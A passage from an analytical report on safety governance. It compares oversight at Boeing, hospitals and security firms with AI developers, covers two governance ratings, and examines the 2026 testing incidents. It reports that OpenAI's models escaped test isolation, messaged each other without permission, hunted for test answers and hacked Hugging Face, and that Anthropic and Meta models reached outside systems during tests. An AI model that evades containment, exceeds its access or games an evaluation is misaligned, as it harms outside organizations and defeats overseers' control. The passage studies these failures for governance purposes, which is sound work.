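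The board's safety committee has a weaker excuse, because directors can ask about factories as well as designs. Four years may have been too short to change a company of Boeing's size, especially during a pandemic, but a company can explain away any accident by saying that its reforms were incomplete. That defense would be more convincing if Boeing had said in 2019 what it expected to improve and by when, such as the share of factory jobs with complete records.

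### Hospitals and the things boards choose to measure

Hospitals are easier to study than aircraft makers because there are thousands of them, and many report how they treat patients and how many of them die. Jiang, Lockee and colleagues (2009) compared such records with a survey of American hospital leaders. Hospitals did better on both treatment and mortality if their boards had a quality committee, set goals for quality and regularly discussed it in meetings. They also did better if the board considered quality when judging senior executives.

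Jha and Epstein (2010) surveyed more than 700 chairs of American nonprofit hospital boards. Fewer than half put quality of care among the board's top two priorities. At the hospitals with the worst records on recommended treatments, no chair thought the hospital was worse than a typical one, and most thought it was better. These chairs could have discovered their mistake by checking national figures, but directors of an AI developer have no such figures, so they could be at least as overconfident without finding out.

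Neither study proves that attentive boards save lives. Directors may enjoy discussing quality more when the results are good, and a well-run hospital may recruit both better directors and better doctors. Tsai and colleagues (2015) make a causal link somewhat more plausible with surveys from the United States and England. Managers monitored clinical quality better where boards paid more attention to it, and hospitals with better management gave better care. But these were all measured at about the same time, so better care could still have led boards to pay more attention to quality.

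A public inquiry led by the lawyer Robert Francis reported in 2013 that the board of Stafford Hospital in England had concentrated on finances, national targets and gaining a more independent legal status while patients suffered appalling neglect. The hospital was not trying to make a profit. A nonprofit structure removes stockholders, but the board still faces pressure to meet budgets and deadlines.

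### When better oversight makes the record look worse

One study of information security looks like evidence against board committees. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) examined security breaches that companies reported between 2005 and 2014, and found that companies were more likely to report a breach in a given year if their boards had a technology committee.

A committee could plausibly produce this result by helping a company notice more of its breaches. Suppose one company suffers ten breaches and notices three, while another suffers six and notices five. The second company is safer but reports more breaches. Companies may also create committees because they are attractive targets or have recently had a scare. Higgs and colleagues found that newer committees and attacks from outside accounted for most of the link between committees and reported breaches, and that the link weakened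 as committees became more established. That fits both explanations, since an older committee may have had time to fix what it found.

They also found that share prices fell less after an outside attack at companies with a technology committee. Investors apparently expected these companies to handle the attack better, though they may have been wrong.

AI developers face the same difficulty with incident reports. A developer that starts monitoring all its internal agents will probably discover more misbehavior than one that does not monitor them. Directors and regulators would learn more from planting known faults and checking how many the company finds than from counting its reports.

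### How much of this applies to AI

The industries above can usually tell whether safety staff are right, at least eventually. AI developers often cannot.

| Field | What people can count | What safety staff can enforce | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Losses, bad loans and share prices | Limits on lending and trading, and capital rules | Regulators who examine banks and, in Britain, approve senior managers |
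| Spaceflight | 135 shuttle flights, two of them fatal | Written technical requirements, with a formal process for waivers | Mainly accident investigators and advisory panels |
| Aircraft | Accidents across millions of flights | Detailed design and production rules | Regulators who certify each type of airplane |
| Hospitals | Deaths, infections and treatments | Accepted standards of care | Inspectors and accreditation bodies |
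| Information security | Breaches, when somebody notices them | Widely used technical standards | Customers' auditors and some regulators |
| AI development | A growing number of incidents, but few severe ones | Mostly thresholds that the developer wrote | European regulators, a few American states and evaluators whom developers invite |

NASA's technical authority could point to a written requirement and refuse to waive it. An AI safety chief with the same formal power would have fewer requirements to cite, because nobody knows exactly which test results make a model safe. That makes it easier for a commercial leader to dismiss an objection as one person's opinion, and the company can also rewrite its own safety thresholds. Separation may therefore achieve less in AI than it did at NASA. But without settled rules, the decision depends on judgment, so it matters even more whether the person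 making it has promised to ship the product.

Britain's approach would be harder to copy. A regulator can decide whether a bank executive took reasonable steps because people broadly agree on how to run a bank. AI developers change their methods every few months, so an executive could defend almost any decision as reasonable by the standards of the time, or be fined for failing to foresee something that surprised the whole industry. Naming someone responsible for each danger would still help directors, even if no regulator could fairly punish that person yet.

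The bank studies also used measures such as share prices and profits, which mostly leave out harm to outsiders. Much of the harm that matters most in AI falls on outsiders, so an AI developer could adopt all of the banks' best practices and still have a financial reason to ignore its safety chief.

The practices that transfer most easily don't depend on knowing how often a system fails. An AI developer can pay for safety work from a budget that the product chief doesn't control. It can require the people who want to launch a model to show that it is safe enough, instead of asking testers to prove that it is dangerous. It can also stop research managers from setting the testers' pay. The support for these measures comes mostly from accidents like Columbia, and investigators who know the outcome can easily overrate the warnings that turned out to be right.

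Boeing's case is a reason to expect less from reorganization alone. One of its passenger jets left the factory missing four bolts, even though the company had a century of experience, detailed production rules and federal inspectors in its factories.

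## What the record of AI companies shows

AI developers have a much shorter safety record than Boeing, and most of what outsiders can compare is documents. Two groups of researchers have graded how developers govern AI risk. In the summer of 2026, three developers with very different owners each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, which also allowed a rough comparison of outcomes.

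### How researchers grade governance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI first published in December 2025, scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Governance makes up a quarter of the total, and the rest covers how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces dangers. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework omits the practice and 100% if it describes an exemplary version.

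| Part of the governance score | Weight | What earns points | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | An owner for each risk, a risk committee of managers, rules for release decisions, a procedure for escalating incidents | G42, 54% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | A risk executive with enough resources, a committee that advises management, people who can challenge decisions, a central risk team, systems for tracking and reporting risk | OpenAI, 48% |
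| Audit | 20% | Internal and external auditors | G42, 58% |
| Oversight | 20% | A board committee for risk, and another body outside the board | Anthropic, 50% |
| Culture | 10% | Commitment from leaders, everyday attention to risk, protection for staff who speak up | Anthropic, 63% |
| Transparency | 5% | Public reports on risks and governance, information for governments and other developers | Anthropic and G42, 72% |

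The researchers set the weights by their own judgment of what matters, since nobody has measured which practices prevent harm. Of the 100 points for governance, about 3 are for having a risk executive and 10 are for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions.

The scoring also gives equal weight to having an advisory committee and having a risk executive, even when the committee can only advise and the executive has a veto. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and zero for a risk executive. Anthropic scored 10% for an advisory committee and 75% for a risk executive. OpenAI's chief executive can decide without the advisory group, while Anthropic's chief executive needs the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement.

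The median governance score was only 20%. A company that copied the best version of each practice from its peers would have scored 75%, so most developers could have promised much more without inventing new practices.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts used public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and survey answers from five companies.

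One of the Index's four governance indicators concerns a company's legal structure and mandate, and the other three concern whistleblowing. The experts could weight the four as they liked, but a developer could probably raise its grade by improving its whistleblowing policy, without changing who is in charge of releases. Five companies appear in both ratings.

| Company | Governance score in the framework study | Governance grade in the Index | Overall grade in the Index |
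|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | F | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− | C |

Among the companies that only the framework study covered, G42 scored 38%, Microsoft 25%, NVIDIA 23%, Amazon 21%, Naver 18%, Magic 10% and Cohere 7%. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which may explain why it fits the criteria better than the others. In the Index, Alibaba Cloud got a D− for governance, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

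The two ratings agree on Anthropic and OpenAI but disagree about Google DeepMind, which ranks last of the five companies in one and third in the other. This is partly because an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review a dangerous model, while the next version mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". The company lost points because its framework no longer named the councils, though they may have continued to work as before.

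### Why a good grade may not mean safer models

Both governance ratings are based on documents and disclosures, not outcomes. A company that promises an outside audit earns points even if it picks a weak auditor and ignores the findings, while one that works carefully but publishes little will score badly. The framework study acknowledges both problems. As an example of the first, it cites xAI's release of Grok 4 without a report on the model's tests, although the company had committed to sharing such results.

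Ratings can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 49% rating is for the May 2025 version of its policy, before the company narrowed its promise to pause.

One area of the Index, "current harms", is closer to outcomes than the others. Its grades draw on models' results in safety tests and companies' incident records, as well as on matters such as privacy and military work. Companies with better governance grades also tended to get better grades for current harms. When the letter grades are converted to numbers, the correlation between the two across the nine companies is about 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match.

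This is weak evidence that governance makes models safer. The same panel gave both sets of grades, and a company with more money and staff can afford both a whistleblowing policy and more safety work. Z.ai failed on governance but still got a C− for current harms, well above Meta's D−.

A newer kind of rating measures model behavior directly. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes large differences in how leading models behave when they work as agents. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did worst. Such a tracker can show which models are a concern, but the gap may reflect how developers train and release open models more than who sits on their boards.

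OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment when the Index came out in July, partly because it ran a broader set of tests than its rivals. During one of those tests, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

### Three companies whose tests went wrong

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had removed some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see the models' full ability, and it relied on isolating them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, exchanged messages without permission and searched for the answers to their test. In July, this search led them to break into Hugging Face's systems.

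The design of the test contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another came from those 198. The models rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer. Somebody at OpenAI had to decide whether to run a test like this with fewer safeguards long before any question of release.

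Hugging Face noticed the attack, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. The company linked the alarm to the attack the next day and disclosed its role on July 21.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw a model exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should not have. The leaders who handled the server crash in early July did not know how significant those messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The framework study had scored OpenAI at 25% for its procedures for escalating incidents, so on this point the paperwork gave some sign of a real weakness.

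OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack, which it had never intended to release, and delayed large training runs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks and that its new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, although the attack had made them more urgent.

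OpenAI's board safety committee oversaw the review and received regular briefings on the emergency controls, according to OpenAI (2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research also investigated the models' behavior and published their own report. OpenAI has not said whether the committee asked for the pause or heard about it after executives had decided. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that security experts thought the company's 37-page account did not answer broader questions about standards and governance.

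Anthropic began reviewing its past tests for similar incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. On July 30, it announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, and it urged other developers to check their own records. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the break-ins had gone undetected earlier in the year.

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, places the incidents between April and July and attributes them to test environments that staff had misconfigured. It also reports a temporary halt to training, tighter security and organizational changes. The halt is doubtful, because Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. An automated summary could easily have confused the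 two companies.

Meta disclosed in the following weeks that its models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, as Axios reports.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | How the break-ins came to light | Best-documented response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | Hugging Face noticed, and OpenAI later traced the attack to its own models | A training pause, outside investigators, and stricter isolation and monitoring |
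| Anthropic | A trust with no financial stake has the right to elect most of them | The company searched its past tests after OpenAI's disclosure | The search itself, a public account and changes to its tests |
| Meta | A founder with about 60% of the votes | The company disclosed them after the other two had come forward | The disclosure |

### What the similar failures say about structure

A foundation, a trust and a controlling founder all failed to prevent break-ins during testing, so none of these structures is enough by itself. But the break-ins are weak evidence about the power to block a release, because they happened before any release decision.

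The list of companies also doesn't show how often each one failed. In a hypothetical case where one company's methods lead to an average of 3 break-ins a year and another's to 1.5, the first has about a 95% chance of at least one break-in during the year and the second about 78%. Both will probably end up on the list, even though the second averages half as many break-ins.

The number of break-ins also depends on how much a company tests. If a company halves the risk in each test but runs twice as many tests, it should expect as many break-ins as before. Developers have not published comparable figures for how many tests they ran with safeguards removed, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate of break-ins per test. A company that never tested its models' hacking ability would have no break-ins on record, but it would release the models without knowing how well they could hack.

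Some developers may also have had incidents that they did not find or did not announce. KQED made this point when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents, and listed Meta among the companies whose silence was little evidence that they had had none. Meta then disclosed its own break-ins. KQED also notes that no law in force required developers to tell the public about such incidents.

OpenAI gets some credit for coming forward. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* argues that a company that didn't care how its safety looked had easier options. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so keeping quiet would have been risky. Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive, since its break-ins had gone unnoticed for months. But that also means Anthropic, which has the best governance grades, was slower than OpenAI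 to notice a problem. OpenAI's monitoring eventually caught its models, while Anthropic found its incidents by going back through old tests.

Counting the incidents together also hides their different causes. OpenAI's models defeated the controls meant to isolate them. If the OECD summary is right, Anthropic's models reached real systems because people had set up the tests badly. The first failure calls for stronger isolation and monitoring, and the second for someone to check the setup before each test. A board might need to ask different executives about each failure.

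Finally, the break-ins are better evidence about the safety of testing than about the safety of products. A developer could run careless tests and still release fairly safe products, or the reverse. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. That is the company's own figure, and even a rare behavior could happen often across a very large number of users.

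Pressure to explain also came from outside the companies. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general demanded more details from OpenAI, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the company published its full report. OpenAI had promised a report in July, so it might have published the same account without this pressure.

### Surveys of companies that use AI

Far more companies use AI than develop it, so surveys can compare hundreds of those that use it. In *The State of AI*, a survey of 1,491 people that the consultancy McKinsey published in March 2025, 28% of respondents at organizations using AI said their chief executive oversaw its governance. This oversight was among the practices most closely linked to a larger reported effect of generative AI on profit, particularly in big companies.

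The link between chief executive involvement and earnings is weak evidence for giving the chief executive more control and worrying less about separate safety staff. Chief executives may get involved where AI already matters most to the business. The link also depends on a small group of respondents, because more than 80% saw no tangible effect on their whole organization's earnings. Earnings also don't measure safety, since a company that skipped its safety tests could still report high profits.

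The accounting firm EY surveyed 975 executives at large companies for an October 2025 report. Those whose companies had real-time monitoring of AI and oversight committees were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report better cost savings. Of all the executives surveyed, 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, such as breaking regulations or getting biased results, and 64% reported losses of more than $1 million.

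If 99% of companies lost money, only about ten of the executives surveyed came from companies that did not, too few to show what those companies did differently. The size of the losses would be more informative, but companies that monitor more closely could look worse because they detect more losses, as happens with reported security breaches.

Both surveys rely on executives' own accounts of their companies, and the firms that ran them sell advice on AI. An executive who set up an oversight committee has a reason to believe it helped. The surveys also mostly measure financial effects. They would record a refund to a misled customer, but probably not what happened to a customer who never complained.

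### Why cause is hard to establish

The most basic obstacle to comparing AI developers' oversight structures is that each structure belongs to a single company. Comparing a trust with a controlling founder means comparing Anthropic with Meta, which also differ in their products, customers and staff. The labels are also imprecise. Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust gained a majority in April 2026 but lost it about a month later, when one of them resigned. For part of the period when Anthropic's models were breaking into other systems, the trust therefore had the right to choose most of the board, but the directors it had chosen were not a majority.

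Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the Index's nine companies known to have a trust or foundation with the right to choose most of their directors, and they took the top two places. If the grades were unrelated to this right, those two would rank highest only 1 time in 36, so luck is not a convincing explanation. But the Index gives points for a company's structure, so the result is partly circular. For current harms, Google DeepMind, which has no such trust or foundation, got the same C as OpenAI.

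People who set up a safety structure probably already cared about safety. Anthropic's founders wanted a careful company, hired staff who agreed with them and then created a trust. If its models turn out to be safer, the reason may be the staff rather than the trust. xAI also fits this explanation, since it gave up its public benefit status while Elon Musk controlled it and later failed the Index.

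The bank studies dealt with this partly by comparing each bank with itself over many years. That works badly for AI developers because their models change so fast. Not For Private Gain calls the Hugging Face attack the most significant test so far of OpenAI's new structure, which was nine months old at the time. The attack doesn't show that the restructuring made OpenAI more dangerous, because the models it had under the old structure were much less able to carry out such an attack. Oversight could also have improved since the restructuring without anyone noticing, because the danger was growing at the same time.

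Competition affects all the developers. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, despite their different owners. Competitive pressure could be strong enough to hide any good a trust or foundation does. The companies also influence one another. Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI had announced one, and several frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. A strict board at one company might therefore make another company safer, and comparing the two would understate the board's value.

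The worst harms are also too rare to compare. Researchers would have more cases if they counted near misses, including break-ins during tests, but near misses help predict disasters only when both have similar causes. The 2026 break-ins happened in tests with safeguards removed, whereas a disaster after release might begin with a customer request that no one had thought to test.
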